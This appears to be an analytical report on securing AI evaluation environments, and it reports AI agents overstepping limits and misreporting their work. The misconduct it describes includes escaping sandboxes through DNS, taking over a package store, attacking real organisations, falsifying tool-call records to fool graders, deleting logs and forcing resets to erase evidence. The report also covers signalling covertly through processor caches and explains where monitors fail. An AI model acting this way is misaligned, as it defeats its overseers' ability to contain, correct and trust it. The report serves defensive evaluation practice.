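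A name is safe only if the testers own it or nobody can register it. Checking that a name is unused is not enough, because a model can claim it, as Mythos 5 did with its package. Internet standards reserve a few website endings for testing and examples, including .test and .example. A model would easily recognise these as artificial, so testers who need realism should register the names themselves.

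The check passes if every name meets one of these two conditions. It misses names that merely resemble the fictional one. It also can't protect organisations that a model finds in some other way, as Anthropic's research model did by scanning the internet.

### 7. Repetition before every run

A passed check becomes out of date when something changes, such as an experiment's parameters, the ownership of a domain name or the files in a shared service. Irregular now wants to review and revalidate its evaluations before each run.

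An environment can also become less secure if its software stays the same while researchers publish new flaws in it. A sandbox that was adequate in January may have well-known vulnerabilities by July.

Repeating every check by hand would be impractical for a firm that runs thousands of simulations in two or three days. An automatic script could compare the fingerprints, send the network probes, run the idle agent and try the reference solution. If the script took two minutes, it would add about 0.3% to a ten-hour run. Testers would repeat the full procedure, including the manual reviews, whenever a fingerprint changed. The harness should not start a run without a recent pass.

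Checks before a run still miss changes during it, some of which the model may cause. An early version of Opus 4.6 cut off its own target, and OpenAI's agents took control of the package store while evaluations continued. Long runs therefore need some of the probes repeated while the model is working.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory wants to run an offline capture-the-flag task in a contractor's environment. The model starts in one container and has to attack a second machine. The environment includes a package store and a DNS service so the model can install tools and find the target by name. All the results in the table are invented.

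| Check | Expected | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of images, rules, prompt and grader | Match the signed specification | Match | Pass |
| Web request from the container and the target to the testers' server | Nothing arrives | Nothing in 60 seconds | Pass |
| Lookup of the testers' domain through the environment's DNS service | Nothing arrives | A query arrives after 9 seconds, and the sandbox gets no answer | **Fail** |
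| Request to the package store for an outside page | Store refuses, and nothing arrives | As expected | Pass |
| File left in the store by one sandbox | A second sandbox can't find it | Not found | Pass |
| The same outside probes from a connected computer | All arrive | All arrive | Pass |
| Reference solution at the start and near the time limit | Flag and full credit both times | As expected | Pass |
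| Idle agent, random flag and wrong flag | Zero points and no alarm | As expected | Pass |
| Planted request to the testers' server | Alert within 15 minutes, and the run stops | Alert after 4 minutes, and the run stops | Pass |
| Fictional company, website and package names | The testers own them | The testers own them | Pass |

If nine checks pass but one finds an open route to the internet, the test should not start, because a single open route makes the environment unsuitable for an offline test. A prompt telling the model that it had no internet access would also be false.

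The fault matters even though the sandbox received no answer, because the query reached the internet and an agent could use the same route to send information out. The probe may not have waited long enough for an answer.

A likely cause is that the DNS service forwards any name it doesn't recognise. The contractor can limit the service to the names in the exercise, and then both sides should repeat all ten checks, because the repair could easily stop the model from finding its target, for example. Running the reference solution would reveal that.

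If the task needs outside lookups, the laboratory and the contractor can redesign it as an online test. They would have to sign a new specification, correct the prompt, add suitable monitoring and approve the risk. If they kept the offline label and noted an exception, the label would still be false. They also need to find out when the DNS setting last changed, because earlier runs in the same environment may have had the same fault.

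### How strong is the sandbox?

The seven steps mostly check how testers have set up the environment. They are less useful for determining whether a model could break out of a correctly configured sandbox into the host machine, a problem that two 2026 studies address.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, which gives a model command-line access inside a container and tests whether it can get out. The container sits inside a second sandbox, which holds a flag and has no known vulnerabilities. A model that retrieves the flag has escaped the container, but the second sandbox should still contain it. The weaknesses in the inner container include misconfigurations, excessive permissions, and flaws in the operating system's kernel and in the software that runs containers.

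Marchand and colleagues found that models could identify and exploit such vulnerabilities. A laboratory can use such results to decide how much isolation a model needs. If a model can exploit a common configuration mistake, the laboratory should not rely on a single container that may have that mistake. But the benchmark measures the model's ability, so a low score does not show that a laboratory's own sandbox is secure. The benchmark's safety also depends on its outer layer, and the absence of known vulnerabilities there gives only limited assurance because models have started to find new ones.

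The other study compares the sandboxes themselves. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, tested five products with their default settings on one kind of server. They examined six properties, such as how much of the host is exposed, what information leaks and how quickly each product adopts security updates. One measure counts how many of 14 system functions that past attacks have used are reachable from inside:

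| Product | Type of sandbox | Functions reachable, out of 14 | How the product updates its isolation software |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Software that imitates a kernel | 5 | Continuously |
| E2B, self-hosted | Small virtual machine | 7 | Default version unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | Small virtual machine | 11 | Every one to three months |
| Daytona | Container that shares the host's kernel | 11 | With the Docker software it installs |
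| Arrakis | Small virtual machine | 12 | Last update in February 2025 |

The three virtual-machine products differ widely in the number of reachable functions, and gVisor, which isn't a virtual machine, has the fewest. A specification that only calls for "a virtual machine" therefore leaves a lot open. But a lower count doesn't necessarily mean better safety, because a reachable function may not be exploitable, and an attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get from there to the host. A container has no separate kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the host directly. For these reasons, Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their six measures into one score.

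Two of their methods would also suit a pre-run check. The first is never to count an inconclusive result as a pass. For example, the engine inside microsandbox has no published vulnerabilities, but they leave it out of the ranking on that measure because the lack of reports may only mean few people have looked. The second is to check each product in more than one place. Arrakis appeared to have no filter on system calls when they examined its main thread, but 32 of its 33 threads had one.

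The study does not cover attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, leaks between different customers' workloads, or signals that programs can send through shared hardware. Its six measures also exclude routes to the internet through package stores and similar services, so a laboratory could choose the strongest of the five products and still repeat OpenAI's mistake.

AISI has also used frontier AI models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations, and published a case study on this on 7 July 2026. Like an audit against the specification, such a search is unlikely to flag a setting that the owners chose on purpose.

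### OpenAI's new controls

OpenAI has announced the most extensive changes of the organisations involved. Its August technical report lists nearly all of them under the heading "Changes made", although much of the text describes work in progress. Later announcements show how far some of it had got by late October:

| Control | Status by late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code | In place as a requirement since August |
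| Two independent network layers, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster | Announced in August as protecting high-risk work; OpenAI added two layers of blocking for the DNS route after the September incident |
| No live internet in frontier training | In place since training resumed on 1 October |
| Removal or restriction of shared services | Partly done in August, with further work under way |
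| Automated probers and decoys that test the controls regularly | OpenAI was adding them in August |
| Continuous red teaming by AI agents | A first campaign has taken place; OpenAI was still developing the continuous version in August |
| A company-wide tool for stopping evaluations | Under development in August |

A control that is "in place" may not cover all of OpenAI's work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, says OpenAI had defined stronger requirements and started to implement them. The strictest level applied to Astra and all cyber-related work, and many workloads remained paused until they met it. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place. An agent in a training run got out through DNS 23 days later.

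The two network layers are meant to fail independently, so that one error does not open a route. The September incident shows that every route needs this protection. Either of the layers that OpenAI has since added for DNS would have stopped the agent, and the DNS service now accepts only a limited list of requests. To test that the layers work independently, OpenAI would have to switch off each one in turn and check that the other still blocks the probe. If it tests both together, one layer could be broken without anybody noticing.

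OpenAI has gone further by separating training from the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents now browse an "offline world" of stored web pages and may communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluations. This removes many possible ways out of the environment, but an offline copy may also contain answers to test questions. In September, the agent found a benchmark's questions and marking script in the stored web before it tried DNS. Missing pages could also make some tasks unsolvable, so OpenAI still needs reference solutions to check that tasks can be completed.

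Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environments. The agents escaped from the virtual machines. They also exchanged messages by changing data in a processor's cache, a small fast memory, and timing how long it took to load. These messages would be very hard to catch with the network probes in step 2, because they don't pass over the network. OpenAI says it fixed the virtual-machine flaws and added monitoring for attempts to collaborate.

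The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* adds that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. An environment can therefore run the latest official software and still have a flaw that the developers have already fixed.

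These discoveries show that the exercise could find serious weaknesses, but not how many remain. OpenAI's agents may also share blind spots with the models they are meant to contain. Outside testers provide a partly independent check. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they announced their findings on 22 October.

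## How can faults be found after the runs, and what becomes of the results?

Checks before a run can't catch every fault, so testers also have to search the records of the runs. The most important record is the transcript, which contains the model's messages, reasoning and tool calls, and the tools' replies. Anthropic found its incidents by searching transcripts it had held for months.

### Anthropic's search of its records

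The break-in at Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have got online. By the second day, Anthropic had found the six harmful runs. The evidence had been in the transcripts, but nobody had searched them for signs of internet access.

To disclose the incidents soon, Anthropic had an AI agent do the first search. It missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, including the January incident, which surfaced in August while Anthropic was assembling material for METR. Searching only the runs that could have had internet access works only if the testers know which runs those are, and Anthropic had already been wrong about that once.

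Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

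Finding the known incidents again is a useful positive control, but a weak one. A scanner that catches four out of four known cases could still be missing up to 53% of cases, at 95% confidence. The true uncertainty may be larger, because Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it set up the wider search. Testers could get a better estimate by hiding in the collection a few dozen transcripts altered to include different kinds of unauthorised access, and counting how many the scanner finds.

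### How many transcripts would people have to read?

Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If k of N transcripts are harmful and people read n of them at random, the chance that they miss every harmful one is approximately

(1 − n/N)ᵏ.

With six harmful runs in the collection, a random sample would need about 55,400 transcripts, or 39% of the collection, to reduce the chance of missing every harmful run to 5%. For an unlimited supply of runs with the same rate of harm, such as future tests, the sample would need about 70,000. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the collection would have had only a 4% chance of including a harmful run.

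At ten minutes per transcript, reading 55,400 transcripts would take about 9,200 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Ten minutes is optimistic for the longest runs, since the Mythos 5 transcript has almost 1,900 actions. Reading that many would probably uncover only some of the incidents. Two of the three incidents in the first review consisted of a single run each, so readers would need to read about 97% of the collection to have a 95% chance of finding all three.

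Harmful runs were much more common in AISI's July evaluation, at 10 in 122. A random sample of 31 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. AISI could cover the whole series with automated scanning and expert reading because the series was so small, and the network alert had pointed to a particular system. AISI may have no such alert to guide its audit of past evaluations.

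Reading transcripts at random is still worthwhile for common faults. If a target fails to start in one run out of twenty, a reader has a 95% chance of seeing the problem in the first 59 transcripts. Readers may also notice faults that nobody thought to include in a scanner's instructions.

### False alarms when the task is to attack

Automated scanners can check every transcript, but even a low rate of false alarms produces a lot of work. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of the 141,006 runs would raise about 1,400 false alarms. Even if it also flagged all six harmful runs, only about one alarm in 236 would be real.

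Requiring a second scanner to confirm each flag can reduce the number of false alarms. If the second scanner also wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, and its errors are independent of the first scanner's, only about 14 false alarms remain. But both scanners must then flag a harmful run for it to be caught. If each flags 90% of harmful runs, both flag 81%, or about five of the six. The errors may not be independent, especially if both scanners are language models reading the same misleading explanation.

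A false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic for cybersecurity tests because, as Irregular points out, ordinary monitoring tools also flag most permitted attacks. Irregular's incidents usually happened late in a run, so a reviewer who checks only the beginning of each transcript would miss most of them. Irregular is expanding its manual review, which it considers necessary but not sufficient for so much data.

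Tests of Anthropic's own cyber classifiers support Irregular's point. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of each incident transcript, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. The classifiers would have stopped the exercise as well as the attacks, so their alarms can't show where a permitted attack became a forbidden one.

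A monitor can avoid much of this problem if it is given the limits of the exercise. In an offline test, it only has to look for connections to public addresses. In a test with internet access, it needs a list of permitted destinations and the permitted uses of each, because the test may allow downloading a tool from GitHub but not proposing a change to somebody's project there. A language model or a person still has to judge whether a message deceives a stranger.

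### How accurate are the automated readers?

Tools that use one AI model to read another's transcripts have become common, but published accuracy figures are scarce. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on three of its incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, scoring actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
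| Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions before they run | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts after a run | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions during the attack flagged | Incident flagged, but probably only because the model described the harm |

No monitor in the table was designed specifically for these incidents. Anthropic has also built monitors that block attempts to leave a sandbox. It reports that they catch this behaviour reliably but gives no percentage.

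The results vary widely between incidents. Auto mode blocked few of the internal research model's actions, possibly because the run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag task, which the monitor's instructions allowed. An exception that reduces false alarms can therefore also make the monitor miss a real attack. Quoting the result for Mythos 5 or the research model alone would give a very misleading idea of how well auto mode works.

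The percentage of actions a monitor flags also doesn't translate directly into its chance of catching the incident. One per cent of the Mythos 5 run would be about 19 actions, but Anthropic thinks the offline monitor would probably have missed the incident, so a few scattered flags evidently aren't enough. Testers should publish how many whole runs a monitor catches, how many harmless runs it flags, and how many flagged actions it takes to alert a person.

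The offline monitor did much better on the Mythos 5 transcript without the model's misleading reasoning, but in the research model's run, it was the reasoning that revealed the harm. Monitors therefore shouldn't always ignore reasoning. Running the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigating disagreements would use the strengths of both versions at roughly twice the cost.

AI readers can also make mistakes when reconstructing an incident. To investigate the July events at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and they made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time.

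GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Using a different developer's model for part of the work might have exposed shared blind spots. But they could not have read the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves in six days, because many were millions of tokens long.

Anthropic could not check all its AI graders' decisions by hand. It is more confident in comparisons made with the same grader than in absolute rates, because a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient distorts a comparison less.

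### When agents falsify the record

All these methods depend on an accurate transcript, but some transcripts from OpenAI's July runs contained false entries. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. The agents made it look as if they were running one command while they ran another. In one case, a command that should have printed one word appeared to return another.

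The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. They may have missed more careful ones, which would be harder to detect. The 7% comes from transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion or of contact with the agents' message board, where the technique was circulating. The share could be much lower among all the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

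The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI was using an automated judge, and they meant to fool it. Wijk and colleagues saw no reasoning about using the technique to deceive people, but a false reply in a transcript can mislead a human reader whatever the agent's motive.

OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. However, Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different copy, or if OpenAI was referring to different attempts. Neither report settles this, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs. Reviewers should therefore ask which copy of the log each monitor reads and how it differs from the copy given to reviewers.

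Testers should store logs outside the sandbox, on a system that the agent can't reach and that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. In the July runs, some agents tried to edit or delete logs inside their containers, but the authoritative record was stored elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent changing its past transcript, though they could not rule it out.

The system should also send each entry out of the sandbox immediately, so that a later reset can't remove it. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied were missing a small amount of activity, partly because of container resets. Some agents tried to trigger a reset to erase recent evidence.

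A log stored outside the sandbox can still be false, because the harness can record only the command it sent and the reply it received. If an agent takes over the part of the system that runs its commands, it can send back false replies, and the harness will record them. Testers need a second record that the agent can't influence in the same way, such as a list of connections from a network gateway outside the sandbox.

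Investigators can compare an agent's transcript with the gateway's log of network requests. Suppose the transcript shows the agent compiling a program for five minutes, while the gateway records 300 outgoing requests from its machine. Either the transcript is incomplete or false, or another program was using the connection. If instead the transcript contains a page that the agent supposedly downloaded but the gateway has no matching request, the page may have come from a local copy, or the agent may have made it up.

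This comparison needs accurate times and a separate identity for every run. The transcripts given to Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those. To check how complete the transcripts were, they took 100 random messages from the agents' board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had written them. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true figure could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

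Network records also have gaps. They may show that a machine sent encrypted data but not what the data contained, and they miss anything that happens within one machine. OpenAI is adding sensors on host computers, which can help fill these gaps. Records from a service that agents have taken over, such as OpenAI's package store, need particular caution. Public websites are also unreliable as the only record, since one agent in AISI's incident edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless.

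Repairs can also destroy the evidence investigators need to understand an attack. When responders found the compromised package store in early July, OpenAI took it offline, then preserved its storage before bringing a new store into use.

### Which results can testers still use?

Once testers confirm a fault, they have to work out which runs it could have affected. These are usually all the runs in the same environment between the last check that showed the environment was sound and the repair. Only a small share of them may have caused visible harm. In Irregular's tests, for example, a model that looked up a technique online could have scored too high without attacking anybody.

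Testers then have four choices, and may choose differently for claims about capability, conduct and containment:

| Choice | When it is justified | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the run | The fault made the run uninformative, and the reason for discarding it doesn't depend on the score | The remaining runs may be easier or harder than the full set |
| Rerun the test | Testers have repaired the fault and still have the same model and settings | The new run may differ in other ways, or the model may have learned from the old environment |
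| Report several results | A rerun is impossible, and the conclusion depends on how testers count the affected runs | Readers may quote only the result they prefer |
| Keep the result with a caveat | The fault could not have changed the conclusion, or would have pushed the result the other way | People may repeat the result without the caveat |

The internal research model in Irregular's tests lost its target partway through its run, so its capability score is unreliable. The score should be discarded, or the run repeated with a working target. The record of the original run should be kept as evidence about the model's conduct, because the attack on a real company happened regardless of the state of the target and is one of the most important findings.

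In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, by contrast, the model could reach its target and still failed. Internet access was more likely to help the model than to hinder it, so testers can reasonably keep the failure as a result, with a caveat. The run shows only one thing about containment, which is that it failed.

Rerunning is often the best choice for a capability claim, but it is not always possible. OpenAI shut down the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. A rerun with a related model would be a new measurement, because even small differences in training could change the result.

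When testers cannot rerun a test, they should report the result under each reasonable assumption, as METR did with its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every assumption leads to the same safety decision, the fault matters little to that decision. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive, and testers should not choose the middle figure just because it looks moderate.

Discarding runs is the easiest choice to get wrong, especially if testers examine only suspicious successes. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs. Reviewers read the successes and discard 20 that used a leaked answer, which leaves 40 successes in 80 runs, or 50%. They don't read the failures, but if the target never started in 15 of them, those runs should go too, leaving 40 successes in 65 runs, or about 62%. Checking only the successes has made the model's success rate look about 12 percentage points lower than it would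 if the reviewers had applied the same standard to every run.

Checking only failures inflates the success rate, because reviewers remove broken tasks but keep successes that the model didn't earn. Even the 62% may be too high if the model looked for leaked answers mainly on tasks it could not solve.

The July ExploitGym runs would probably have this problem. OpenAI found that almost all the tasks discussed on the message board were ones that no model had ever solved. If testers discarded every run that had contact with the board, because those agents had help from others, the success rate among the remaining runs would rise without any change in the models' ability. Repeating the whole set with properly isolated agents would be better.

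Testers can reduce these biases by writing the rules for discarding runs before they see the scores. Reviewers should apply the same checks to successes and failures, ideally without knowing which is which, and a second person should decide unclear cases. Testers should publish the original score, the corrected score and the number of runs removed for each reason, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the correction.

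## What evidence about the environment should a safety claim carry?

People outside a laboratory rarely see its network probes, reference solutions or logs. They usually have to judge a safety claim from a system card or a risk report, Anthropic's periodic assessment of how dangerous its models are. Both contain conclusions based on tests, so both should describe the test environments in enough detail for readers to see what those conclusions depend on.

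### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, specifies several parts of the test environment. All its cyber capability results come from Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. One of the tests is ExploitBench, in which models write attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reports that models get five attempts per flaw, each limited to 300 turns. The graders replay each attack with a different memory layout, so a model can't pass by copying in a leaked address.

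Anthropic also ran the whole test with the harness set to prompt the model to keep trying if it stopped early without full success. This helps distinguish a model that can't write an attack from one that gives up, which affected Opus 4.7's score on ExploitGym.

Besides the model, its budget and the grader, a safety claim should separately describe network access, because a model without safeguards may be working on an isolated machine or on one that can reach the whole internet.

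Such an entry might not have helped for Mythos 5. Anthropic published that model's card in June, about six weeks before it discovered that Irregular's exercises were online, so describing them as offline would have been an honest mistake. Readers therefore need the result and date of a check, as well as the setting the developer intended.

In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic reported that the model was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as writing attacks, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm results like these. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or configurations that the public can't use. The reviewers found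 similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and rated Anthropic above both for disclosing contamination and for comparing its models with competitors'. Readers who can't rerun a test can only examine its description, which is a reason to make it more detailed.

Readers also need to know what a developer left out. In July, Anthropic listed five cyber capability evaluations in the card for Opus 5. The September card has sections on four of them but none on the fifth, CyScenarioBench. A developer may drop a test because models have mastered it, it takes too long, or its environment was faulty, and readers would interpret the earlier scores differently in each case.

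An adequate entry can be short. With invented figures, it might look like this:

> We ran 20 tasks ten times each in March, in a contractor's environment that we and the contractor had specified as offline. Before every run, we sent probes from each machine, and none reached our outside server. Classifiers were off. Reference solutions passed on 18 tasks, and we report the other two separately. We discarded 11 runs in which the target had stopped, following a rule we wrote before seeing the scores. The monitor caught all 30 planted events.

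### Conclusions that changed after July

Anthropic revised one published risk conclusion because of the incidents. In April, it had judged the overall risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview to be very low, although it had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought these errors posed no significant risk with that model, but that more capable models would require greater rigour. In its Risk Report of 14 August, it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept that rating in the September card, explaining that the incidents had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported "very low".

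Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the rules. The company uses such audits to argue that the risk is low, so the discovery that they can miss this behaviour is also evidence about the risk. This makes it hard to maintain the distinction in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which concludes that the change reflects uncertainty and not new evidence.

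ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, points out that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also became worse retroactively in the August report, after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The gap affected ordinary use rather than a test, but it led to the same kind of error, because Anthropic had based a conclusion on a safeguard that was not fully in place.

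Anthropic also became less sure of its conclusion about automated AI research, in this case because its tests had become too easy, not because they were misconfigured. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the report's explanation that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

No developer appears to have withdrawn a published capability score because of the July incidents, and perhaps none needed to. But a developer that has rechecked its scores should say so publicly, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a score held up under review or was never reviewed.

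### A safety case with its premises written out

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is safe. Writing down the premises of such an argument helps people see which ones failed. Suppose a sandbox that should be offline is online, but the monitor catches an agent using the connection. The premise about isolation was false, but the premise about monitoring held in that instance.

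The argument that a model lacks a capability has more premises than it may seem. Suppose a laboratory claims that a model working alone can't take over a small company's network, because it failed all 200 runs on 20 practice tasks. As well as an argument that the tasks resemble real networks, the laboratory needs these premises about the environment:

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The tested model is the one the claim covers | Fingerprint of the model version, and its settings |
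| Every task was solvable throughout the run | Reference solutions that pass at the start and near the time limit |
| Tools, time and harness were adequate | Rates of tool errors, and extra runs with a better harness or a larger budget |
| The model tried | Transcripts, and runs in which the harness urges it to continue |
| The network was as specified | Probes from every machine to an outside server |
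| The grader recognises success | Full credit for several different correct solutions |
| No run affected another | A fresh environment for each run, and no shared service that agents can write to |
| The records are complete | Planted events, and a comparison of transcripts with network logs |

If the laboratory is 95% sure of each premise, the probability that all eight are true could be anywhere from 60% to 95%, depending on how the possible errors are related. If the errors are independent, it is about 66%. Increasing confidence in each premise to 99% raises the lower limit to 92%, so checking several premises moderately well can help more than checking one perfectly.

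The consequences of a false premise depend on the fault, and unsolvable tasks damage this argument most. If seven of the 20 tasks have no solution, 70 of the 200 failures provide no evidence about the model, and the claim rests on the other 13 tasks. If those are the easier ones, the laboratory may have to narrow the claim.

Unintended internet access makes the premise that the test was offline false, but the conclusion that the model lacks a capability may still hold. Outside help would normally raise a score, so internet access probably didn't cause evaluators to underestimate a model that failed. There are exceptions, such as a model that abandons a solvable task to search for the answer online. But internet access also invalidates a separate argument, that the test was safe to run without safeguards. A laboratory should make that argument before the test starts, and it depends on the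 test being offline even if the capability claim does not.

If the live monitor isn't working but the transcripts are complete, people can read them later, as Anthropic did. The capability claim can still hold, although the monitor wouldn't have alerted anyone in time to stop a dangerous run. If the transcripts are incomplete too, the laboratory loses most of its evidence that the tools worked and that the model tried, so it can't explain the 200 failures. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record AI systems' actions as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

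### Who should check the environment?

The developer is the obvious candidate to check the test environment, since it writes the prompt, knows the model and can stop the test. Its own reviews can find many problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfigurations.

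But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer. A company-wide security effort that began in the same month overlooked evaluations, especially those that third parties ran. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Most of the checking falls to the organisation that runs the test:

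- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's own interface, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model under test tries to break out beforehand, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The tester confirms that each task is solvable in principle.
- A monitor that knows the limits of the exercise watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends a run that exceeds them.

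The prompt must also express limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but a claim that there is no internet access would be false and might mislead the model.

A contractor that follows these practices is still checking its own work for a customer that wants a quick result. Irregular and OpenAI have both promised to help develop common practices, Irregular through its white paper and OpenAI by bringing together national institutes, evaluators and other laboratories. Common practices would make contractors easier to compare, but someone would still have to confirm that each contractor follows them.

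Outside evaluators who work within a company can do some of this. METR reported in March that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks reviewing OpenAI's monitoring.

The value of such work depends on what the outsiders can examine. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible. But in a statement that Anthropic included in the September card, METR said it had relied primarily on background information and what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. If a faulty environment had distorted Anthropic's scores, the error could have affected METR's conclusion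 too.

In its June 2026 progress report, METR calls periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for judging misalignment risk than reports on a single model at its release. There is also a good case for assessing test environments periodically, because testers reuse them. Irregular's open connection affected models from several companies over months, so a review tied to one model's launch would have covered only a small part of the problem.

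Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, provides for external review of its Risk Reports. METR published reviews of two sections of the August report, 67 and 83 days after the report appeared. By then, Anthropic had relied on the report's arguments in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A late review can still improve the next report. Reviewers who work only from documents can also find a weak argument more easily than an open network route.

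### Investigations after an incident

METR also wants independent researchers to lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the most serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, which METR published on 28 July. Investigators would examine how the models' reasoning developed, which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies address the causes.

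A full investigation would require running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. This could take weeks or months, though METR suggests a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

The six-day investigation at OpenAI in August was much smaller and did not cover the earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it (reposted by beSpacific, 2026). Some critics argue that a developer shouldn't get credit for an independent investigation on these terms. They would prefer an investigator with the access and editorial independence of air accident officials.

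METR's longer investigation at Anthropic comes closer to its proposal, but the questions METR proposes are mostly about models and their training. To explain a misconfiguration, investigators would also need the written specification, the history of the network settings and access to the contractor's staff. Without these, they might learn very little about why the connection was open, even if they learned in detail why Mythos 5 used it.

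### Objections to outside verification

Irregular's usual turnaround of 48 to 72 hours leaves an outside verifier little time to check the environment. Most checks don't need the new model, however, so the contractor and the verifier can do them before it arrives. The exception is the supervised breakout attempt, because Anthropic wants the model under test to make it, ideally at length. Developers who want that would have to hand over the model earlier or wait more than two or three days for all the scores.

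The staff time seems easier to provide. Each of METR's reviews of monitoring took one or two people three weeks, whereas Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy this spring. There may be too few outside groups with the necessary skills. METR reported in August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to evaluate monitoring systems and investigate incidents.

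Developers also have reason to restrict access because transcripts and unreleased models contain secrets. But someone can send network probes and run a reference solution without seeing the model's weights or any real transcript. Reviews of behaviour need much more access. For those, Irregular proposes agreeing before an incident on a framework for sharing transcripts, which would avoid negotiations during an emergency.

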